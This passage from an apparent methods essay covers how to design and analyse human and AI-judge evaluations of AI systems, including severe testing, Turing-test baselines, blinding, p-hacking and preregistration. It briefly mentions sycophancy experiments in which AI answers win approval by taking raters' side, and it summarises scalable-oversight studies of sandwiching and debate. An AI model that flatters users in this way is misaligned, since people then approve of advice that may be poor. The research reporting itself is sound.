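Passing the test therefore shows that the model is not much worse than a typical rater, and the allowance sets how much worse it can be. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students and 0.1 for crowd workers. They give experts the largest allowance because experts are expensive and reliable. But researchers often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept that those consequences are relevant and ask researchers to justify whatever value they choose.

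The choice of allowance often decides whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues tried a range of allowances on ten datasets, nearly every model passed at allowances above 0.3 and nearly every model failed at allowances below 0.05. At the recommended values and without examples in the instructions, at least one of six models passed on eight of the datasets.

The test's usual calculation needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues advise 50 to 100. With an allowance of 0.1, the test typically needs 100 to 150. The adviser study has plenty of raters for the test but too few answers. In a study with only three raters, "at least half" means two people, which is a small basis for a claim about human raters in general.

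Weak raters can make the test easier to pass. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a model that was much more accurate than the raters passed even with no allowance. When the raters were unreliable and had many categories to choose from, the model and the person it was compared with both rarely matched the other raters, and the resulting ties helped the model. A team could therefore get a favourable result by recruiting careless raters. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the raters agree and to use a small allowance when agreement is low.

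A model can also pass the test without distinguishing good items from bad. People gave 89% of the summaries in one dataset the top score for factual consistency. Mistral-7B also gave mostly top scores and passed the test for this quality, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with people's. For tasks with categories, Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer, so it would beat every individual rater but never give a minority answer. They propose variants of the test for unbalanced scores and for subjective tasks.

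He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, use a different test of whether a model can replace a human rater. They swap the model in for each rater and use an equivalence test to see whether the group's Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on ratings of political statements (p = 0.155). Because this method measures whether the model fits into the group, a model more consistent than people could fail it.

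Neither replacement test rules out a bias toward one system. A model's ratings may be as close to the other raters' as any person's on most items and still score long answers a few points too high, which would be enough to create a false finding across 10,000 items. Researchers who collected human ratings for a replacement test can also use them to correct the model's scores, if the rated items are a random sample from the study and nobody used them to tune the model.

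## Designs that favour the hypothesis they test

Correcting an AI judge's scores removes one source of bias, but researchers can introduce others before anyone rates an answer, when they choose the threshold, comparator, answers, raters and question. Some of these choices make a favourable result likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

### What makes a test severe

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a confirmation of a theory should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper objected that Adler could have explained any behaviour this way.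 Adler could have said that a man who tries to drown a child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who dies saving one feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, on the other hand, predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. When astronomers checked during the eclipse of 1919, finding no shift would have refuted the theory.

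The philosopher Deborah Mayo has adapted this idea to statistics. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test is severe, meaning that the hypothesis would very likely have done worse on the test if it were false.

The adviser study shows how badly a test can do on that condition. Assume that 70% of people would approve of any fluent answer, and that 80% would approve if the researchers' hypothesis, that the adviser gives good advice, were true. The researchers count the adviser as a success if at least 7 of 12 raters endorse it. It would then pass with probability 0.98 if the hypothesis were true and 0.88 if it were false. The effect of a pass on the odds of the hypothesis is:

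odds after = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

A pass is 98% likely if the hypothesis is true and 88% likely if it is false, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% probability before the study should now give it 53%. A fail would have been more informative, because it is six times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, but even a false hypothesis would fail only 12% of the time.

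| Endorsements needed | Passes if false (70% approve) | Passes if true (80% approve) | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 88% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 10 of 12 | 25% | 56% | 2.2 |
| 12 of 12 | 1.4% | 7% | 5.0 |
| 93 of 120 | 4% | 79% | 18 |

With 12 raters, a higher threshold makes a pass more convincing, but a good adviser will often fail. Only a larger panel can make a pass convincing without often failing good advisers.

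The exact number of endorsements is more informative than whether the adviser passed. The adviser got 8, which is more likely if 70% of people approve (23%) than if 80% do (13%). The researchers would report a success, although their result is slight evidence against their hypothesis. With these two rates, only 10 or more endorsements would favour the hypothesis.

Setting a threshold below the base approval rate is a biasing selection effect under Mayo's definition, which includes specifying a test criterion in a way that violates the severity requirement. Announcing the threshold in advance doesn't make it harder to pass.

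Mayo does not accept the likelihood ratio, the number in the last column, as a measure of severity. One reason is that it compares only two hypotheses. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over it, but barely tests whether the true figure is 90%, 50% or 10%. Another is that the ratio is the same whether researchers stated their hypothesis beforehand or made it up to fit the data. Mayo is responding to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), who argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that a test can be stringent only in relation to some alternative. They also object that Mayo's requirement gives no extra credit for precise predictions, although a correct forecast of which three days it will rain next month is more impressive than a correct forecast of three rainy days.

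This dispute affects how to report a result, but the adviser study is a weak test on either view. If the hypothesis were false, the study would have failed to support it only 12% of the time, and "most raters will approve" is a vague prediction.

### Missing and weak comparators

The 70% base approval rate was an assumption. Researchers can measure the actual rate by having raters judge a comparator under the same conditions.

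The 1960s computer program ELIZA has served well as a baseline. It imitates a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people type and replying from templates. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), people chatted with one partner and decided whether it was a person or a machine. ELIZA convinced them it was a person 22% of the time and the best version of GPT-3.5 did so 20% of the time, so a score of about 20% doesn't require a modern language model. Without ELIZA for comparison, GPT-3.5's score might have suggested that it was starting to seem human.

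A comparator can also be so weak that beating it proves little. Raters might prefer the adviser's answers to ELIZA's simply because they are relevant, even if the advice is not wise. The best comparator matches the system in everything except the quality being tested. To test whether people approve of the adviser's advice and not its prose, researchers could also show them equally long and polite answers with generic content. To test whether the adviser is worth using, the right comparator is the current version of whatever people would otherwise use, given equally careful instructions.

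### Hand-picked answers and friendly raters

Suppose half of an AI adviser's answers would please 80% of people and the other half would please 50%, for an average of 65%. A team that picks the most impressive answers for its study will report an approval rate close to 80%, and a larger panel will make that estimate more precise without moving it closer to 65%. This can happen even when the team sincerely believes that it chose typical answers or left out only a few glitches. To avoid this bias, the team can draw requests at random from those that real users send and keep the first answer to each.

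Researchers can also favour their hypothesis by choosing which system to test. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a comparison of three consumer chatbots, included only models released before 1 July 2026, a cutoff set in advance. A rule like this prevents a team from replacing a model that does badly with a newer one.

The choice of raters can matter even more. If the population is evenly divided on whether to endorse the adviser, 12 raters drawn from it will produce at least 7 endorsements 39% of the time. If four of them are replaced with colleagues who each have a 95% chance of endorsing it, the figure rises to 81%. This can happen even when the colleagues are honest, since people who build a system together often agree about what a good answer looks like.

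Some papers use their own authors as raters, and their mistakes may tend to favour the paper's hypothesis. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* cites several psychology studies in which two-thirds of recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, rather than the half expected without bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting strangers from the population the claim covers. If only the authors know enough to judge, they can rate answers without knowing the source and report their ratings separately.

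### Raters who know the source

Raters who know which answers come from the new system may let their expectations affect their ratings. Researchers' expectations can also influence a study, an effect called experimenter expectancy. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman et al., 2015) found that studies without blinding tended to report larger effects and more significant p-values. Holman and colleagues note that these biases are strongest when researchers expect a particular result, measure something subjective and have an incentive to confirm their prediction. All three conditions apply when a company's staff rate its own chatbot for helpfulness.

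The best estimates of the size of this bias come from medicine, where trials often depend on an assessor's judgement of a patient's condition. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review in which assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated odds ratios by 36% compared with blinded assessors. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* gives a range of 27% to 68% for different types of outcome.

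The bias seems to depend on how much judgement it takes to assess the outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no average effect of unblinded assessment when it combined objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessment was 0.64 times the odds ratio from blinded assessment (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). This is the same 36% exaggeration expressed as a ratio, so the two reviews are not separate evidence for it.

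The medical figure gives a sense of scale, though nobody has shown that it applies to AI evaluations. A bias of this size would raise approval of the adviser in an evenly divided population from 50% to 61%. The chance of at least 7 endorsements from 12 raters would rise from 39% to 69%.

The effect may be larger when people report on themselves. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefits by 0.56 standard deviations compared with blinded patients. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is 0.84 points. Users who rate their own satisfaction with a chatbot are in much the same position.

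Researchers can't correct an unblinded result by subtracting an average bias. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concluded that lack of blinding can distort subjective outcomes by an unpredictable amount in either direction. In AI studies, for example, some raters may be impressed by the technology and others may distrust it. Trials also differ in many ways besides blinding, so *The impact of blinding on trial results* reports low confidence in comparisons between trials. It reports moderate confidence in the few trials where blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. In those trials, the unblinded assessments also exaggerated benefits.

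Researchers have to remove more than the label to blind raters, because length, layout and stock phrases can also reveal the source. Rewriting everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, hides many of these clues. Researchers can check their blinding by asking raters at the end to guess the source of each answer. If two sources are equally common and raters guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. A team that suspects a label effect can measure it by showing one group the answers with the label and another group the same answers without it.

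### Questions that invite a yes

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are. In a separate sample, about 57% agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame. If the two samples had similar opinions, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both.

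The question "Do you agree that this answer is helpful?" has a higher base approval rate than one that offers both possibilities, such as "Is this answer helpful or unhelpful?" An introduction that describes the AI adviser as a breakthrough could raise the rate further. Researchers can use balanced wording, or ask half the raters whether the answer is helpful and half whether it is unhelpful. If the two versions give different results, the wording accounts for some of the approval.

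Order can also influence a choice. In Ohio's 1992 elections, the order of names on the ballot varied between precincts. Miller and Krosnick found that, in races where order made a difference, the candidate listed first had an average advantage of about 2.5 percentage points. Most small AI studies can't detect an effect of that size, but it could produce a false finding in a study with thousands of comparisons. Randomising the order is easy. It also matters when raters see answers one at a time, because a mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one.

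### Results that rival explanations also predict

Even with a good comparator, strangers as raters and neutral questions, a study can produce a result that several explanations predict. People may endorse the adviser because its advice is good, because it writes well or, as in the sycophancy experiments, because it takes their side. As with Adler's theory, fitting the evidence doesn't establish the hypothesis that the adviser is wise, because the other explanations also fit the endorsements.

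Researchers can look for a case where the explanations predict different results. Suppose they add one answer that is as fluent as the rest but contains bad advice. If raters respond to the quality of advice, perhaps 20% would endorse this answer, and if they respond only to fluency, 70% would. With 12 raters, the probability of 5 or fewer endorsements is 98% under the first explanation and 4% under the second. That result would multiply the odds that raters respond to quality by about 25, compared with 1.1 for the original design with the same number of raters.

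The planted answer tests whether the raters' approval is worth counting, not whether the adviser's own advice is good. Several planted answers would test this better than one, since raters might reject a single answer for some unrelated reason. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies similar reasoning to predictive algorithms. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what its designers intended as a hypothesis, and proposes a test that would probably catch an algorithm that doesn't.

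### ELIZA in the Turing test

In the Turing test reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators exchanged text messages with a hidden person and a hidden AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Because every game includes a person for comparison, guessing gives 50%, and interrogators who are inclined to believe a partner is human can't raise every system's score. In earlier tests of this kind, people identified older language models more than 90% of the time, which shows that a system could fail.

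The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), reports how often interrogators judged each system, rather than the real person, to be the human. Some systems had a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

| System | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 |
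| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 |

Jones and Bergen's main hypothesis was that interrogators would be no better than chance at telling the systems with a persona from people. A system passes this test if its score is not significantly below 50%. This criterion alone favours the hypothesis, because a system could also pass if the interrogators weren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were not just guessing.

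ELIZA is a crude check, because people who can spot a 1960s program may still miss subtler differences. The GPT-4o results are more reassuring, because interrogators could also spot a modern language model.

Under either comparison, a system can pass because it played too few games. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of its 76 games against online workers, which was not significantly below 50%. The same win rate over 147 games, as many as the persona version played, would have been significantly below 50% (one-sided p ≈ 0.03). Among students, the 95% interval for the win rate of Llama with a persona runs from 36% to 55%, so the students' true rate of identifying the human could be as high as 64%.

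The second hypothesis, that interrogators would choose the AI more often than the person, was much harder to satisfy. Inattention can't explain such a result, and a small number of games makes it harder to show. Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with a persona more often than the person (p < 0.001). In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of 150 games, which was only just significant after a correction for multiple tests. ELIZA won 17% of 95 games.

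Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and two main models that did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. They then tested the selected prompt and models on new participants, so luck in the exploratory study could not inflate the final scores. However, this selection limits the claim to what these models can do with a good prompt, as GPT-4.5 won only 35% of its games overall without the persona. The outcome also measures something narrower than intelligence. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

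### The sandwiching experiment

Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" in 2021 to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. They then test whether ordinary people can use the model to get reliable answers without help from the experts.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, and people had only five minutes for each question. They could chat with the model but had no way to check its claims about the exam subjects.

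| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Bowman and colleagues compared assisted people both with people alone and with the model alone. With only the first comparison, the model would have looked helpful even if everyone had copied its answers to the story questions. The second rules this out, because people who copied the model could not have beaten it by much. The margin also depends on how the model alone is questioned. Assisted people beat the directly questioned model by 18 points on both tasks, but beat the best method, in which the model reasoned 20 times and used the highest-scoring attempt, by only 10.

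Participants also answered all the questions with the model's help before answering a different set alone, and they saw the correct answer after each question. Anything they learned would have improved their unassisted scores and made the model look less helpful, though tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they didn't fit a design that requires people who know less than the model. But people who already know most of the answers have little to gain, so excluding them favours the hypothesis. If neither had gained anything from the model, including them would have reduced the average improvement from 18 points to 15 on the exam questions and from 28 to 23 on the story questions. The main finding would still hold, but it would be based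 on only five people per task.

With the model's help, participants' confidence rose by 26 points on the exam questions and 37 on the story questions, more than their accuracy did on both. If the outcome had been participants' own reports of whether the model helped, the study would probably have overstated the model's value.

Later researchers used similar designs to study debate, in which two sides argue for different answers and a person who hasn't read the source text decides between them. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and compared debate with a demanding alternative, a single adviser who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text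 nor the debate. The difference is larger in the 2024 study partly because debate was compared with a weaker alternative. The original exam questions are now of little use for sandwiching, because leading models score at least the 90% estimated for experts.

### In defence of lenient designs

A lenient first study can be honest exploration. Researchers who don't yet know whether raters understand the question have no reason to recruit 120 of them, and a strict threshold at that stage could end a promising project by chance. Jones and Bergen chose their prompt leniently in this sense, which did no harm because a stricter test followed. Leniency becomes a problem when researchers report the exploratory result as if it were the test, and readers often can't tell which they are looking at. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists the protocol, pilot runs and baselines among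 the things evaluators should settle before a study. However, its reporting tool leaves pilot runs and advance commitments to separate records because evaluators seldom publish them.

Researchers may also resent the suggestion that they rigged a study. A biased design is poor evidence of bad intent, since confirmation bias is largely unintentional, and someone who believes in a system will tend to think of questions that it answers well. But good intentions don't make a test severe. Mayo argues that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough, and that the test must be one that would have found them. The final data alone can't show whether it would have. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) explains that, on Mayo's account, critics have to audit the whole context of a test, including the parts that researchers didn't report.

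The most practical objection is that some teams can't recruit enough raters. A team that needs heart surgeons, for example, is unlikely to find even 120, which is roughly the number needed to tell 80% approval from a known base rate of 70%. If researchers have to measure the base rate in a second group, they need about 230 people in each group. If the same people judge both outputs, about 120 are enough, provided that only one in five would give the two outputs different verdicts.

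This is a good reason to accept a small panel, but it doesn't justify the other choices. Random order, balanced wording and hidden sources take almost no effort. Including a deliberately bad answer adds a few minutes for each surgeon and can make a panel of 12 far more informative. If even these steps are impractical, the researchers can still describe what the surgeons thought without presenting it as a test that the system passed.

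### Letting critics set the test

Researchers find it hard to spot the weaknesses of a design that favours their own hypothesis, so some invite their opponents to help design the study. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration. The two sides agree on an experiment for which they predict different results, write down their predictions and run the experiment together, usually with a neutral arbiter.

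Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published an early adversarial collaboration in 2001. Kahneman had found that people often judge a combination of two things to be more common than one of them alone, and Hertwig thought ambiguous wording explained much of this. The two tested new wordings, with Mellers as arbiter. The mistake persisted under some conditions and disappeared under others, and Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the results differently. Adversarial collaboration may not end a dispute, but neither side can complain afterwards that the other chose the test. In a larger project, published in *Nature* in 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions in advance, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

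In the adviser example, a critic might say that any fluent answer would win 70% approval, while the researchers expect 80%. The critic could choose the comparator and write some of the planted answers, and both sides could agree to require 93 endorsements from 120 raters. Before collecting any votes, each side would state what it would concede if the result went against it.

Critics can bias a design too. If a critic insisted on 12 endorsements out of 12, the adviser would fail 93% of the time even if the researchers were right. The two sides should calculate the chance of a pass under both hypotheses and agree that the threshold is fair before they recruit anyone. A friendly colleague may share the researchers' assumptions, so a better critic is someone who has publicly doubted the claim and would be embarrassed to see it pass.

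## Choices made after the data are seen, and what reruns find

Researchers who agree on a design with a critic still have to decide, once votes come in, which raters to keep, which outcome to put first and when to stop collecting votes. By then they can see how each decision would change the result, so the agreed design no longer protects the study.

### Many analyses of one dataset

Suppose that six of the adviser's 12 raters were students. All six endorsed the adviser, but only two of the other six did. The researchers could report any of these results:

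| What the researchers do | What they report | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Count every rater's final verdict | 8 of 12 endorse the adviser (67%) | 0.39 |
| Drop three of the four who rejected it, as careless | 8 of 9 endorse it (89%) | 0.04 |
| Report the students alone | 6 of 6 endorse it (100%) | 0.03 |
| Switch to single answers and let ties pass | 17 of 20 answers pass (85%) | – |

A reader who sees only one of these results can't tell that the others were available. The two small p-values are also wrong, because the calculation assumes that the researchers would have tested the same nine or six people no matter how those people voted.

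Stopping when the result looks good has a similar effect. If the population is evenly split, a majority of 12 raters will endorse the adviser 39% of the time. If the researchers are willing to recruit up to eight more people, one at a time, and stop as soon as endorsements outnumber rejections, the chance of a majority rises to 62%, even though they never drop a vote or misreport a number.

Researchers who record several outcomes get several chances of a lucky result. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level avoids a false positive 95% of the time. If there are five independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is:

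1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

If there are no real effects, testing 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Ratings by the same people are rarely independent, since someone who finds an answer helpful will often find it clear too, so with five such ratings the chance would usually be between 5% and 23%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five outcomes, each must reach the 1% level, which takes 11 out of 12 endorsements instead of 10 out of 12.

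In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and 20 observations in each condition. They counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice could find at least one significant result.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
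| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

A researcher who started with 10 observations per condition and tested again after each new one, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time. The 60.7% rate applies to someone who uses all four freedoms and reports whichever result is significant, so it isn't an estimate of how many published findings are false.

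Simmons and colleagues also used such freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than those who listened to another song (p = 0.04). To prevent results like this, Simmons and colleagues would require authors to decide beforehand when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and report the results with any excluded data included. They would also require at least 20 observations per condition unless collecting that many would cost too much. The adviser study would not meet this standard.

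### Flexibility without intent

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that these problems can arise even when a researcher runs and reports only one test, if different data would have led them to run a different test. Suppose the adviser's researchers glance at the votes, notice that students liked it, and test only the students. They have a good reason, since students are the most likely users. But if the other raters had liked it instead, the researchers could have tested only them and explained that older people are harder to impress. Testing only the more striking of two groups gives a false positive about 10% of the time, the same as testing both and reporting the better result.

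Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to consider analyses researchers never ran, because a p-value depends on what they would have done in imagined repetitions of the study. They add that flexibility in analysis would matter much less if effects were large, samples big and measurements precise. Small human evaluations seldom have all three.

### Excluding ratings that disagree

In the ReproHum project, about 20 laboratories rerun human evaluations from natural language processing. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report that all six experiments chosen for the first round had flaws. In three, the researchers had improperly excluded raters or ratings. Two had coding errors, and two had mistakes in the reported numbers. In one of the six, raters had to type their scores as a comma-separated list, and some entered too few.

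Some flaws were more serious than others. One program kept only the last mistake in each sentence, so its error counts were wrong. A script from another paper would have shown raters one system's outputs twice and omitted another's, but its authors said they had introduced that error after the experiment, while documenting their code. Finding flaws in all six experiments therefore doesn't mean that all six conclusions were wrong. Six is also a small sample, and it included only experiments whose authors could supply the details. Thomson and colleagues see no reason to think that experiments with missing details have fewer flaws.

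Reviewers would have had little chance of catching most of these problems. In *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter explains that reviewers usually can't see the code, the rating interface or the raw data, and would rarely have time to check them. Reiter cites Carlisle's analysis of trials submitted to a medical journal. Carlisle judged 1% worthless from the papers alone, but 26% when the detailed data were available.

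One exclusion rule is simple enough to work through by hand. Four people scored the fluency of sentences from 0 to 2. The researchers dropped every rating that was more than one median absolute deviation (MAD) from the sentence's median. The MAD is the median distance of the ratings from their own median. For ratings of 2, 2, 0 and 1, the median is 1.5 and the distances are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the MAD is 0.5. The rule keeps ratings from 1 to 2 and drops the 0. Thomson and colleagues illustrate it with three sentences:

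| Ratings | Median | MAD | Ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 |

(They give 0.75 for the first sentence, which is the mean distance, but the rule drops the same rating either way.)

Before the exclusions, the 12 ratings form 18 pairs, of which 4 match (22%). After the researchers drop three ratings, 10 pairs remain and the same 4 match (40%), because all eight of the lost pairs were disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha, with the scores treated as categories, rises from −0.09 to 0.28.

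The MAD is the ratings' median distance from their centre, so when no distances are tied, half the ratings lie at least that far away. A cutoff of one MAD therefore removes a large share of ordinary ratings. The usual cutoff is three MADs, which would remove none of these 12. Thomson and colleagues doubt that looking for outliers among four numbers makes sense at all.

Researchers sometimes need to exclude raters, such as those who click at random. They can do so safely if the grounds have nothing to do with whether a rater agrees with the others or likes the system. For example, they can fairly exclude a rater for failing an attention check written in advance, but not because the rater's scores "looked odd".

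### What to fix in advance

Researchers preregister a study by posting their hypothesis and methods on a public website before they collect data. Sites such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework add a time stamp. Researchers can still change the plan if something goes wrong, as long as they report the change and explain why they made it.

The AsPredicted form has eight questions, which van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, reproduce and explain. The adviser's researchers could have answered them like this:

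| Question | Entry for the adviser study |
|---|---|
| Data collected already? | No votes. The 20 answers exist. They are the adviser's first replies to 20 requests drawn at random from last month's users. |
| Hypothesis | More than half of the adults on the recruitment panel would endorse the adviser. |
| Main outcome | Each rater's choice between "endorse" and "do not endorse" for the adviser as a whole, made once, after the last answer. Votes on single answers are secondary. |
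| Conditions | One. Every rater sees all 20 answers, in a new random order and without the source. |
| Analysis | Exact binomial test against 50%, two-sided, at the 5% level. Success means 10 or more endorsements out of 12. |
| Exclusions | Anyone who fails both attention checks or skips more than two answers. The next person on the list replaces them. The paper will also give the result with everyone included. |
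| Sample size | 12 complete raters. Nobody counts votes until the twelfth has finished. |
| Anything else? | Comparisons between students and others are exploratory. The adviser's version and settings stay fixed. |

Under this plan, 8 endorsements would not count as a success. The researchers could still report that 17 of 20 answers passed with ties included, or that every student approved, but readers would know that neither was the planned test. The sample-size question might also have led them to calculate statistical power, which would have shown that 12 raters were too few.

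Even a careful plan may leave gaps. A rule that excludes raters who skip more than two answers doesn't cover a rater who gives the same vote 20 times in 40 seconds. The researchers would then have to decide whether to exclude that rater, and report the result with and without that rater's votes.

### The debate over preregistration

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that preregistration lets readers distinguish confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, from exploratory research, which looks for one. Both are useful, but a p-value has its usual meaning only in confirmatory research. They say that registering takes little extra work, particularly for teams that already have to describe a study to an ethics board. Researchers who fear that someone will steal their idea can keep the plan private until they publish. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of computational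 linguistics papers and found four that mentioned preregistration.

They also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, while a bad design can still be corrected. If the reviewers accept the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan or explain their departures from it. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in the field that offered this.

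*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections to preregistration as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. One objection is that most NLP experiments reuse existing datasets, so researchers can run the experiment first and register only the hypothesis that worked. The sceptic accepts that registering before data collection would solve this, but points out that it would allow only one registered study per dataset. This objection is weak for human evaluations because each one collects new votes, which researchers can't see in advance, though they can still run an unreported pilot.

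The sceptic also worries that people who have publicly predicted a result will feel bound to defend it, and will search harder for an analysis that supports it. If that happened, a reader could catch it by comparing the paper with the plan. Other objections are harder to dismiss. Students may choose safe hypotheses because registered work looks more trustworthy, and researchers may register ideas to claim them and then never do the work. Negative results would also remain hard to establish, because one good experiment can show that a method sometimes helps, but showing that it never helps would take an experiment in every setting.

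Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the field should require preregistration only for confirmatory research in which a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal decisions. That standard would require a plan for a study of an adviser that answers questions about medicines, but not for a study of one that suggests recipes. However, they mean plans that reviewers assess. The case for filling in a form with eight questions is strong even for the recipe study, because it takes far less time.

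Gelman and Loken, quoted by van Miltenburg and colleagues, say that preregistration "hardly seems possible" for most of their own projects because they learn so much by looking at the data. Researchers in that position can explore first and then preregister a second study to check what they found. They can also explore while they build a system and preregister only its human evaluation.

### Registering for the next model

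Preregistration works for human raters because their votes don't exist when researchers register the plan. But researchers can produce an AI judge's scores at any time, change the instructions and produce them again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers settle the whole procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model isn't available when they register, they can't tune their instructions to it.

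Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time. They tried 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models. When a set produced a false effect on one model, it failed to produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. When they then followed their own method, six of the seven sets that had produced a false effect on the latest model before registration failed to produce one on the first eligible model released afterwards.

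These figures are less impressive than they look, because Thomas and colleagues counted very small deviations as false effects. In the diary task, a model only had to choose the second day 53% of the time, whereas a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Of the 184 usable results in their table for this task, 44 reached 53% and only two reached 59%. Because 76% of all the results fell below 53%, about 76% of the false effects would have disappeared even if each model's result had been unrelated to the last one's. In fact, 73% disappeared. This fits the premise that such effects rarely carry over, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a researcher has found a large effect by tuning. The method also needs a significance test at the end, because 27% of the false effects in the diary task survived.

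The median wait between registration and the next eligible release would have been about ten days. The method suits studies that use an AI judge as a measuring instrument, but it can't test a claim about one particular model, because the next release is a different model.

### How many studies can be repeated

The most direct check on a result is to run the study again with new raters. To find studies to repeat, the ReproHum project began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*). It set aside 61, including those that needed specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

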